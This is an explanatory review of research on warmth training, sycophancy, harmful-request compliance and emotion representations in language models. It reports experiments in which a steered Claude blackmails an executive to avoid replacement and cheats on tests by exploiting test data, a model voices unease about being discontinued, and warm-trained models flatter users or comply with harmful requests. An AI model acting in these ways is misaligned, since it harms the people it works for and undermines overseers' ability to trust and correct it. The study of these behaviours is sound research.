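The researchers do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have these effects. Companies may use more sophisticated training, and real messages may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question. They also note that definitions of warmth and sycophancy vary. On the other hand, they trained on general conversations, while companion apps may use far more intimate ones, and they tested mainly questions with clear answers, not personal advice. They cite the GPT-4o rollback as a sign that the problem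 already affects released products, although the withdrawn update had changed rewards as well as personality.

All five models date from 2024, and nobody has reported the same experiment on the strongest current ones. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored sycophancy separately from how well a model acknowledges feelings. They found that eight newer models still struggled to be both honest and kind in long conversations. The models tended to give in to the user under sustained pressure, and they became cold when instructed to put accuracy first. This suggests that warmth and accuracy still conflict, but the researchers did not train these models to be warmer, so the result can't show whether warmth training would make them less accurate too.

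## Whether warmth or the rest of the training data causes the losses

The Oxford researchers concluded that training for warmth itself made their models less accurate. Their argument has three premises:

1. Models fine-tuned on warm replies make more mistakes than the original models.
2. The warm replies differ from ChatGPT's original replies only in tone.
3. Fine-tuning on the same conversations without the warmth does little or no harm.

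If all three claims hold, the warmth must cause the extra mistakes. Mistakes increased in all five models. The evidence that only the tone changed is weaker because it comes from a check of 50 replies. Most of the dispute is about whether the conversations are harmless without the warmth. As evidence that they are, the researchers trained models on cold rewrites.

Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o write the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If GPT-4o got a fact wrong while making a reply warmer, the cold version probably repeats the mistake, so factual errors in the rewrites are unlikely to explain why the warm models did worse than the cold ones. But the experiment included no model trained on ChatGPT's original replies.

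The control was also weaker for GPT-4o than for the open models. Cold training of GPT-4o tended to become unstable, so the Oxford Internet Institute researchers used a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 for the cold version and 0.25 for the warm one. Each training step changed the cold version less, so it was less likely to lose abilities.

### The no-tone control

Shi and colleagues added the missing comparison in October 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B on the three versions of their 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. These versions contained the original replies ("no-tone"), warm rewrites made with the Oxford instructions, and replies with a tone suited to the subject ("adaptive").

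The no-tone version makes it possible to split a warm model's change in score into two parts:

warm − original = (no-tone − original) + (warm − no-tone)

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning on these conversations at all, and the second is what the warm rewriting adds. Llama's score on TriviaQA, for example, was 0.66 before training, 0.64 after no-tone training and 0.60 after warm training. Fine-tuning accounts for 2 points of the loss and warm rewriting for 4. The table gives the same split for three tests that the Oxford researchers also used, in points out of 100:

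| Test | Llama: fine-tuning / warmth | Qwen3: fine-tuning / warmth | DeepSeek: fine-tuning / warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 / −4 | −5 / −4 | −14 / +9 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 / 0 | −9 / +3 | −3 / +1 |
| MedQA | −2 / −1 | −3 / −1 | −10 / +1 |

On average, fine-tuning lowered scores by 6.3 points and warm rewriting raised them by 0.4. Across the ten tests other than the one for empathy, the warm models beat the no-tone models in 16 of 30 comparisons, lost in 11 and tied in 3. This is good evidence that warmth did not cause most of the loss in these models.

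The evidence that warmth causes no losses is weaker. Warm Llama did worse than no-tone Llama on six of the ten tests, and both Llama and Qwen3 lost a further 4 points on TriviaQA. That test has only 500 questions, so a 4-point gap could be due to chance, and its scoring requires an exact match, which can penalise a correct answer in unexpected wording.

Some of the losses from fine-tuning may also have little to do with knowledge or reasoning. Untuned Llama scored 0.39 on the mathematics test with a minimal system prompt and 0.65 with the Oxford warmth prompt. Changing the prompt alone raised the score by 26 points, so the score depends on more than mathematical ability. Llama's 14-point fall after no-tone training could partly reflect a change in how it sets out its answers.

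### Why the two controls disagree

The cold control found little loss and the no-tone control found a lot, but they differed in almost every respect:

| | Cold control | No-tone control |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Replies | Warm rewrites that GPT-4o made cold | ChatGPT's originals |
| Models | Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o | Three models with about 8 billion parameters |
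| Questions | Open-ended, marked by GPT-4o | Mostly multiple choice or exact match |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Batch size | 16 | 32 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |

The LoRA settings for the cold control apply only to the two open models. If each conversation counts as one example, those models received about 200 updates, while the no-tone models received about 500 at twice the learning rate. Stronger training on unfamiliar material can make a model forget more.

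Model size probably matters too. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift from the kind of text a model saw in pretraining, and finds that a model needs enough capacity to learn new material without forgetting the old. Most of its experiments used models of up to 46 million parameters, far smaller than any discussed here. But the Oxford results fit the idea, because Llama-3.1-8B was the only model in that study to lose much on a general knowledge test. However, the Oxford researchers never trained a cold version of it for comparison.

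The source of the replies could also matter. ShareGPT's original replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, while GPT-4o wrote the cold ones. Imitating an older model's answers might harm a newer model regardless of their tone.

The two teams' results hardly conflict on Llama-3.1-8B, the one model both trained. In the Oxford preprint, warmth training barely affected the model's accuracy on plain questions and reduced it most when users said they were sad. Shi and colleagues did not test their ShareGPT models on sad users, so the no-tone control provides little evidence about the Oxford finding that matters most for emotional support.

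A single experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, several times each, on the same conversations with five kinds of reply:

- the original replies
- paraphrases by GPT-4o that keep the original tone
- warm rewrites by GPT-4o
- cold rewrites by GPT-4o, made directly from the originals
- replies that the model being trained wrote itself before training

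They would use both teams' training settings and both ways of scoring, and ask every question with and without sadness and a false belief. If warmth is responsible, the warm models should do worse than those trained on same-tone paraphrases at every model size. If distribution shift is responsible, the warm and same-tone models should do equally badly, and models trained on their own replies should lose much less. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that training on self-generated text greatly reduces forgetting. Both effects may well be real, with distribution shift causing most of the loss on plain questions and warmth mattering more when users are upset.

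### Losses without fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is." In the body of the paper, they attribute the losses to both the conversations and the tone, and their prompting experiment supports this more cautious claim.

The Oxford warmth prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 0.73 to 0.62. It lowered Llama's scores from 0.74 to 0.58 on TruthfulQA, from 0.55 to 0.43 on MedQA, and from 0.43 to 0.22 on a test of medical reasoning. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so forgetting cannot explain these losses. Prompt length is not a good explanation either, because another fairly long prompt, which put accuracy first and warmth second, raised Llama's scores on the same three tests.

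As in the Oxford team's own prompting test, not all the effects were bad. Llama's TriviaQA score rose slightly with the warmth prompt, and its mathematics score also rose.

### Tone assigned by task

If a mismatch between training data and tests causes the losses, data that resembles the tests should reduce them. Shi and colleagues built their second dataset, the 4,803 examples with tones set by hand, to test this. It drew on these sources:

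| Tone | Share | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 39.6% | Mathematics (900), logic (500), law (500) |
| Professional | 29.1% | Medical exams (500), medical reasoning (500), safety (400) |
| Warm | 16.7% | Mental health conversations (800) |
| Firm | 14.6% | Three collections of prompts that invite sycophancy (703) |

GPT-4o wrote one set of replies in the assigned tones and another that was warm throughout. Training on either set did much less damage than training on ShareGPT. On mathematics, Llama lost 1 point after training on the uniformly warm replies, compared with 14 after no-tone ShareGPT training. For DeepSeek, the losses were 0 and 27 points.

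This supports the distribution-shift explanation, with two reservations. Half of the examples come from the training portions of four of the tests, so the models had trained on very similar questions. The set is also less than a third of the size of the ShareGPT one, so the models received about 150 updates instead of 500. Shi and colleagues consider the result more impressive because the set is small, but less training could itself explain why the models forgot less. They did not train on a tone-neutral version of this set or a ShareGPT set of the same size, and either would have helped test the explanation.

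The honesty results are the clearest evidence in the paper that tone matters. The test, MASK, first finds out what a model believes, then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Original | ShareGPT: no-tone / warm / adaptive | Smaller set: warm / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.42 / 0.70 | 0.27 / 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 0.31 | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.22 / 0.51 |
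| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.62 |

With the smaller set, uniform warmth reduced honesty in all three models, by 23 points for Llama. Adaptive tone gave better results than uniform warmth in all six comparisons, though Llama and DeepSeek still scored lower than before training when the smaller set was used. MASK has only 125 questions, so the smaller gaps could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all six comparisons favoring adaptive tone.

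The two sets of replies may differ in more than tone. GPT-4o was writing new answers, and telling it to be firm with a mistaken user probably made it disagree more as well as write in a firmer style. The results therefore favour teaching a model when to disagree, which is slightly different from making it less friendly.

Adaptive-tone training did not solve Llama's sycophancy. On forced-choice questions, the model avoided the sycophantic answer 3.7% of the time before training and 9.6% afterwards. After uniformly warm training on the same questions, the rate was still 3.7%.

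### A reward for empathy

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 prompts based on EmpatheticDialogues. For each prompt, the model analysed the user's situation and then replied. A second language model scored whether the analysis understood the user (s₁), whether the reply expressed that understanding well (s₂), and whether it met an unspoken need (s₃). The reward was roughly

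r = 3 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + 1/s₃) + 0.5b − 0.001 × max(0, n − 768)

where b is a general quality score and n is the length in tokens. The first term is a harmonic mean, which punishes uneven performance. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54, so the model cannot make up for misunderstanding the user by sounding kind.

The model's score for empathy in counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its TriviaQA score fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and its honesty score from 0.26 to 0.20, while its mathematics score stayed at 0.87. These losses are a little harder to attribute to unfamiliar text, because the model learned from replies it had written itself. But the prompts came from one narrow kind of conversation, and there was only one training run, with no comparison model rewarded for something other than empathy.

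### EMOFACT

Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to test how accurately models answer emotional users. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each one, such as "Deadline in 30 minutes. I need this now." The correct answer stayed the same in all 13,312 resulting versions. They tested Llama and DeepSeek before and after training on the smaller set.

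Emotion did not consistently hurt the warm models more than the originals. On TriviaQA, emotional sentences lowered the original Llama's score by 4 points and the warm Llama's by 5, but lowered the original DeepSeek's by 4 and the warm DeepSeek's by 1. This differs from the Oxford result for Llama, but the training data also differed, and the averages here combine sadness with three other emotions. EMOFACT also doesn't add the kind of false beliefs that the Oxford researchers used.

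The largest loss occurred in a model with no warmth training. Original Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 0.43 to 0.29 when the user expressed emotion, partly because the model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Accuracy was 0.42 when the emotion came before the question and 0.17 when it came after. Someone who asks about a symptom and adds that they are desperate may need both an answer and some concern, but the model tended to leave out the answer.

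Honesty improved with emotional language in all six versions, by 5 to 24 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that it makes the models more careful, but it may instead make them more evasive. MASK measures whether a model's statements contradict its beliefs, and a model that responds to the user's distress and ignores the request may avoid such a contradiction. Reading a sample of the replies would show which explanation is right.

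### The new empathy evaluators

Both sides of this dispute need to know whether a model has actually become warmer or more empathetic. Shi and colleagues trained four small evaluators on about 45,000 texts with empathy ratings. One sorts a reply into five levels and turns its probabilities into a score:

s = (p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄) / 4

Here p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of the four levels above the lowest. A reply with a 50% chance of being in each of the top two levels scores 0.875.

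The researchers compared the evaluators with people's ratings of pairs of replies to the same message. In one kind of pair, the empathetic reply appeared beside a very short neutral one. In the other, both replies had similar length and advice, and only the empathy differed:

| Evaluator | Agreement on easy pairs | Agreement on subtle pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Five-level classifier | 90.7% | 60.7% |
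| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 57.2% |
| SocioT warmth | 11.7% | 50.7% |

None of them is good at the subtle pairs, although counting near-ties as disagreements lowers the figures. In one such pair, somebody has packed all the cutlery before moving house and has nothing to eat a takeaway with. The empathetic reply says how frustrating that is, and the other says these things happen to everyone. People might reasonably find the second reply reassuring.

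The Oxford study used SocioT to measure warmth, so SocioT's result on the easy pairs raises doubts about those measurements. SocioT tends to give short texts higher scores, and in a separate probe "OK." scored higher than several sentences of sympathy. However, the Oxford researchers scored only the first 300 characters of each reply, which limits the effect of length, and human raters confirmed that their models had become warmer.

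Shi and colleagues scored the models trained on the smaller set with six evaluators (four of their own, GPT-4o and Gemini), and the uniformly warm models had the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons. Adaptive tone lowered five of Qwen3's six scores. So the adaptive models were more honest but sometimes less empathetic, though Shi and colleagues present the method in their abstract as improving both.

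### Disagreeable users in the training data

Fine-tuning on supportive conversations can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests, as well as less accurate. In a June 2026 paper, Cheung and Yang tested models on 300 such requests. Fine-tuning on 1,431 EmpatheticDialogues examples raised the compliance rate from 40% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 60% to 88% for Mistral-7B and from 37% to 59% for SmolLM3-3B. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 94% to 90%. Lahnala and colleagues had reduced toxic output with text rich in questions, but data selected in the same style also raised compliance in the first three models.

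Cheung and Yang suspected that the problem was how the people in the data behave. If users are always pleasant and the replies always go along with them, a model may learn that being warm means complying. They therefore tried conversations with users who score low on agreeableness, meaning they are blunt, sceptical and hard to pressure. The same number of these examples lowered compliance in all four models, with the largest drop in Llama, to 51%.

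Those conversations differed from EmpatheticDialogues in many other ways, so the researchers ran an ablation in which every version started from the same ShareGPT source. They changed only the replies, only the users, or both. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests with which each model complied:

| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
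| None (original model) | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Warm replies | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| Disagreeable users, original replies | 18.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
| Disagreeable users, warm and de-escalating replies | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |

A de-escalating reply stays calm and acknowledges the tension without returning the hostility. Training that combined such replies with disagreeable users led to lower compliance than ordinary warm training in all four models, although only Llama's difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. SmolLM3 and Qwen still complied slightly more often than before any training, although the paper describes the combination as improving safety on all four models. On a separate set of 265 adversarial prompts, the combination did better than ordinary warm training on every model except Qwen.

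Training on disagreeable users with unchanged replies usually worked best, but it did not make Qwen or Mistral warmer. Like the Oxford study, this experiment also lacks a control model trained on the ShareGPT conversations with neither side rewritten. The low compliance could therefore come from the disagreeable users or from ChatGPT's original replies, some of which are probably refusals.

The scoring adds to this uncertainty. A program counted a reply as compliant if it contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Original ChatGPT replies contain many of these phrases, and warm rewriting may remove them, so a warm model that refuses without using them could be counted as compliant. A reply that apologizes and then helps would be counted as a refusal.

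Three other features of the design make the result less certain:

- Cheung and Yang chose low agreeableness by comparing ten personality types on Llama, using the same harmful requests as in the main experiments. Llama's large improvement is therefore partly a result of the selection, and the other three models are a fairer test.
- The instructions for writing de-escalating replies told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests and avoid agreeing with manipulation. The ordinary warmth instructions did not. The data may have taught refusal directly, as well as through the style of conversation.
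- Cheung and Yang used a learning rate 20 times that of the Oxford open models and trained for five passes. The Oxford researchers found no change in refusals after warmth training, and gentler settings may be part of the reason.

The researchers also looked for an explanation inside the models by estimating one direction in the activations for warmth and another for compliance, then measuring how closely the two aligned. If they pointed the same way, making a model warmer would also make it more compliant. But ordinary warm training reduced the alignment in SmolLM3 from 0.049 to 0.021 while compliance rose by 14 points, so this measure does not explain the change in behaviour.

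The most encouraging result comes from mental health conversations. Using 1,000 examples from MentalChat16K, Cheung and Yang found that pairing disagreeable users with de-escalating replies led to less compliance than ordinary warm rewriting on all four models and both sets of prompts. SmolLM3 complied with 8% of the 300 harmful requests instead of 25%. Qwen complied with 66% instead of 74%, still well above its original 51%.

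Low compliance can also mean that a model has become less useful. In a published five-turn example, the model trained on ShareGPT with disagreeable users and de-escalating replies responded to every question about a security tool with nearly the same general description. It never gave the harmful answer, but it also stopped answering the harmless questions. To rule this out, researchers would need to test both harmful and harmless requests and have people judge the replies, rather than a list of phrases.

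## The emotions a model expresses as its own

Training data can shape the feelings a model claims for itself, as well as its responses to other people's. When a chatbot writes "I'm so sorry" or "I give up", a reader might draw any of three conclusions:

- The model writes as if it had feelings.
- The model has internal representations of emotion concepts, and these affect what it does.
- The model feels something.

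Chatbots write as if they had feelings. Experiments provide good evidence that emotion representations affect behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and weaker evidence that they do in Google's Gemma models. None of these experiments shows whether a model feels anything, and asking the model doesn't help, because developers train models how to answer that question.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

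For the study it published in April 2026, Anthropic listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or about 1,200 per emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is

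vₑ = mₑ − m

where mₑ is the average activation for stories about emotion e and m is the average across all 171 emotions. Persona vectors come from a similar calculation, but here the contrast is with all the other emotions instead of with the absence of a trait. The researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed from every vector the directions that explained half of the variation there.

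The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changed between versions of the message. As the dose became life-threatening, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell. The model also separates the user's emotion from that of its own reply. Activity along the "loving" vector rose just before Claude's reply whether the user was frightened, rude or bored.

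But the vectors respond in the same way to the emotions of users and of people in stories, so they are not specific to Claude's own character. They also follow the current phrase more than any lasting mood. The researchers trained a separate classifier to detect a lasting emotional state, but on ordinary documents it mostly picked out passages with little emotional content. If someone says that Claude was "desperate" during a task, the evidence supports only that the same pattern kept recurring. The model might still retrieve an emotion from earlier in the conversation when needed.

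### Steering tests

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activations as it worked:

h′ = h + sNv

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, N is the average length of activations at that layer, and s is the strength. At s = 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation.

In one experiment on preferences, Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, then steered the model as it read half of the activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would turn a 50% chance of choosing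 an activity into 77% and 15%, respectively. The steering strength was 0.5, ten times that in the table below.

Two other experiments concerned misconduct. In the first, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In the second, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers, and it could meet the tests' speed requirement only by exploiting a regularity in the test data.

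| Steering, at strength 0.05 | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These effects are large, but the blackmail rates come from an earlier, unreleased version of the model, not the one people use. Anthropic tested the earlier version because the released one recognises the scenario as a test so often that it does not blackmail anyone.

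Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion is pleasant does not explain the results. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations in its reasoning.

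Steering Claude towards "calm", which had prevented misconduct, also made it more sycophantic across the test set, as did steering towards "happy" or "loving". In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude put this down to coincidence and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With strong steering towards "loving", it told the user they might be "painting with extraordinary intuition". Steering away from the three emotions made replies harsher. A developer who made a model calmer or more loving to fix one fault might therefore make it more sycophantic.

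Steering shows that a representation can change behaviour, but there is less evidence about how much it does so without steering. The researchers wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each 50 times. Versions with more "desperate" activity tended to produce more blackmail.

### Emotions that became more active after pretraining

Anthropic applied the same vectors to the pretrained model and the finished one, and measured their activity just before each reply. Later training increased the activity of the vectors for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad, and reduced it for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate. The changes were similar on neutral and emotionally difficult questions (correlation 0.90), so they look like a general change of manner.

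The pretrained and finished versions of the model also replied differently. When a user called the model "basically perfect", the pretrained version wrote that it was flattered, while the finished version wrote that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable". When asked about being discontinued, the pretrained version reported no strong sense of self-preservation, while the finished version wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

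Anthropic suggests that training moved Claude away from both gushing enthusiasm and defensive hostility. That fits the pattern, but the study did not vary the training data, so it can't show which examples or rewards were responsible. It also assumes that each vector represents the same thing before and after training.

### Replications

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the vector extraction on the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B. He kept every setting Anthropic had disclosed and had Claude write 205,200 new stories. The main axis of variation among the vectors again correlated with people's valence ratings, at 0.72 compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, almost the same as Claude's 0.66, but only in later layers and with all 171 emotions. The median correlation across random sets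 of 27 emotions was 0.43, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

Hollowell carefully replicated the less surprising part of the study. He found a valence correlation of 0.48 even in the fixed vectors that Gemma assigns to words before it processes them, and Anthropic had expected a simple model to show something similar. He did no steering, so his results can't confirm that the emotion vectors affect behaviour. Because Claude wrote the stories, his results show how Gemma represents emotion in Claude's fiction, which may differ from how it represents emotion in ordinary writing.

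*Gemotions*, a project self-published on Hugging Face, tried steering on a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B. The model blackmailed in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with added desperation, 91% with calm subtracted and 82% with calm added. With 100 trials per condition, the largest gap, 9 points between subtracting and adding calm, has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could plausibly produce it. The project's description of these results as a demonstration of causal influence is therefore too strong. The results fall in the order Anthropic's study would predict, but the causal findings still come mainly from one company's tests of its own model.

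### Distress in Gemma

The best evidence on how data change a model's expressed emotion comes from Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer, whatever its quality. Many tasks were impossible number puzzles, such as reaching 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without passing through 150. The user replied, "No, that's not right. Try again." Other conversations began with simple factual questions or requests from real chatbot users, and some of the rejections were insulting or sarcastic.

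Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, scored a sample of the replies and was within one point of Claude's score on 78% of them. After eight turns on the puzzles, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma-3-27B had reached a score of 5 or more. Gemini models also showed distress, but for every model outside these two Google families, fewer than 1% of conversations reached that score. Gemma's replies ranged from apologies for its "absolutely abysmal performance" to capital letters and rows of crying faces. Gemini Flash sometimes refused to continue, saying it would no longer answer messages that said "Wrong".

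To find the source of this distress, the researchers gave pretrained and finished models the opening of a reply and scored how each continued it. When the opening was a neutral start to a puzzle reply, finished Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, pretrained Gemma in 2%, and the finished Qwen and OLMo models in none. The pretrained models of all three families behaved fairly similarly, so the later training seems to have increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the others. Google has not released the details of Gemma's later training, so the specific cause is unknown.

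### Training on 280 pairs of replies

To create calmer examples, Soligo and colleagues added reassurance to the puzzle prompts, telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible counted as a success. This lowered the average frustration score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, though 10.5% of replies still scored at least 5. They kept conversations that scored 0 or 1 throughout, removed the reassurance, and paired 280 calm replies with frustrated ones to the same puzzles.

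They trained Gemma on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair, it lowers the loss

L = −log σ(β[(log p(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁺)) − (log p(y⁻) − log p₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the calm reply, y⁻ is the frustrated one, p is a reply's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the original model. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in p. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the calm reply by 5 and lowers that of the frustrated one by 5, the loss falls to 0.31.

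After one pass through the 280 pairs, the average share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to factual questions and hostile users, although all the training examples were number puzzles. Scores on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies failed, and a version using examples from an enthusiastic "teacher" made Gemma slightly more emotional. The researchers note that fine-tuning made replies longer, which left more room for emotional language. The examples may also have contributed. One calm reply, with a frustration score of 0, contains the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." A model trained to imitate this reply learns to apologise in the same way, whereas DPO trains the model on how the reply differs from a worse one.

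The change also appeared in the model's activations. The researchers measured how strongly the activations at each layer favoured about 1,200 emotion words. In frustrated conversations, negative emotions in Gemma's middle layers peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal before DPO and about 0.5 after it, even when the model processed the same frustrated text. Changing only layers 25 to 30, or 30 to 35, worked almost as well as changing all of them, but changing only the layers from 40 onwards did not. This suggests that the training did more than block emotional words at the last step, because changing the late layers should have been enough for that.

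This is reasonable evidence that DPO changed more than the wording. But the measure relies on emotion words, so it could miss a representation that affects behaviour without making those words more likely. Applying Anthropic's vectors to Gemma before and after DPO would be a useful second check.

### The proposal to curate pretraining text

Anthropic proposes to shape these reactions earlier, during pretraining, by including more examples of healthy emotional regulation, such as resilience under pressure, composed empathy, and warmth with appropriate boundaries. Anthropic adds in the full study that examples about AI characters, or about Claude in particular, might have more effect.

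Decent evidence suggests that Claude's emotion representations come largely from pretraining. The vectors work on both the pretrained and the finished model, and Hollowell found a similar structure in a model with no assistant training. If so, changing the pretraining text should change the representations, but Anthropic's study did not test this prediction.

The closest evidence is mixed. Soligo and colleagues cite a case in which training documents led a model to repeat details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. They also cite work by Tice and colleagues, who report that filtering datasets can reduce this kind of problem. Both findings support the idea that stories about AI affect a model's character, though neither concerns emotion. The Gemma results are evidence against this idea, because the pretrained models were similar and the large differences came later. But those models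 had probably learned from similar web text, so comparing them reveals little about what deliberate curation could do.

When the researchers had the DPO-trained Gemma continue a partly written, extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5, about the same as for the pretrained model. DPO had taught Gemma to avoid spiralling into distress, but not how to recover from it. This weakness favours the proposal, because stories in which people fail, become upset and then recover would at least provide examples of recovery.

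Researchers could run a small-scale test by pretraining three copies of a model on the same text, adding stories of recovery to the first, equally long stories without emotional setbacks to the second, and nothing to the third. After giving all three the same assistant training, they could reject each copy's answers for eight turns and also have each copy continue a partly written distressed reply.

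### Open character training

Developers who want to change a finished model's manner can also write data about that manner directly. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a full recipe, which they tried on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes a line about being comfortable acknowledging imperfections humorously.
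2. Have a larger model answer prompts while following the constitution, and have the small model answer the same prompts without it. Train the small model by DPO to prefer the larger model's replies.
3. Have the new model write about itself. Ten prompts, such as a request for a biography of its character and values, produce 10,000 texts, and 2,000 more come from conversations between two copies of the model. Fine-tune the model on all 12,000.

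The last step gives the model details that the constitution leaves out. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The last step also makes the character more stable. In one test, the original model gave the first reply and the trained model continued the conversation. A classifier then guessed the intended character from the continuation. Its F1 scores were 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained without the last step and 0.86 to 0.95 for models trained with it.

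The recipe works for almost any emotional manner. Its 11 characters include a loving assistant that validates feelings, a candid one devoted to human flourishing, and a remorseful one that apologises too much and keeps seeking reassurance. To see which traits a model favoured, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly had it choose one of two traits to adopt without naming it, then had a judge guess which it had chosen. Before training, the top trait for Gemma 3 4B in one version of this test was "anxious", which is consistent with the distress in the larger Gemma model. Training all three models to be loving made their initially different rankings of about 150 traits much more alike, raising the average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87.

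The paper reports no loss of ability except in a deliberately harmful character, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving character and to 47.9 with the flourishing one. The flourishing character is supposed to tell hard truths, so the similar drops suggest that something other than a loving tone was responsible. The models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and other models did most of the judging, so it is uncertain how people would experience these characters.

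### Expression, neutrality and suppression

A developer could use these methods to pursue one of three policies:

- **Expression:** reward the model for showing emotion where it suits the situation, and for mentioning it when it affects a decision.
- **Neutrality:** train the model to respond calmly to pressure, so that strong reactions seldom arise.
- **Suppression:** penalise emotional language, whatever happens inside the model.

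Neutrality and suppression can produce identical text, so a developer has to look inside the model to tell which one the training has achieved. That matters because of an objection that Anthropic raises against suppression:

1. Emotion representations can affect what a model does.
2. They can do so without leaving a trace in the text. When the researchers steered Claude towards "desperate", it cheated more often, sometimes with reasoning that read as calm and methodical.
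3. A penalty on emotional language changes what the model has an incentive to write, and it may leave the representations alone.
4. Suppression could therefore remove the warning sign and keep the cause. It might also teach a habit of concealment that spreads to other subjects.

Experiments on Claude support the first two steps. The last two are plausible but untested in Claude, because the researchers created the hidden desperation by steering the model rather than by training it to hide desperation.

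Soligo and colleagues provide the best evidence that training on outputs does not always teach a model to conceal emotion. Their training rewarded Gemma for calm text without using any internal measurements, yet the internal signs of negative emotion also fell. But the researchers warn against relying on this in more capable models. Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest that it could not manage its replies strategically, and a stronger model might be able to. They are especially wary of training a model's written reasoning to look calm, because developers use that reasoning to spot trouble.

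A display of emotion is informative only if it matches what is happening inside the model, and developers can use character training to produce a loving or remorseful manner at will. A model that always writes "I'm delighted to help" reveals no more about its internal state than one that never mentions delight. Emotional displays can also deepen users' attachment to a model's personality. But a model can be too neutral. If it has no reaction to alarming news, it might fail to treat the news as alarming. The "afraid" activity that rose with the Tylenol dose probably helps Claude respond with suitable concern.

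The best policy may depend on whose situation the emotion is about. If a student has failed an exam, "I'm sorry, that sounds awful" is useful, and training should leave room for it. "I feel terrible that I keep failing you" puts the student in the position of comforting the model. The Gemma experiment gives developers good reason to train for neutrality in place of this second kind of reply, provided they also check for internal signs of emotion and don't penalise the model's reasoning.

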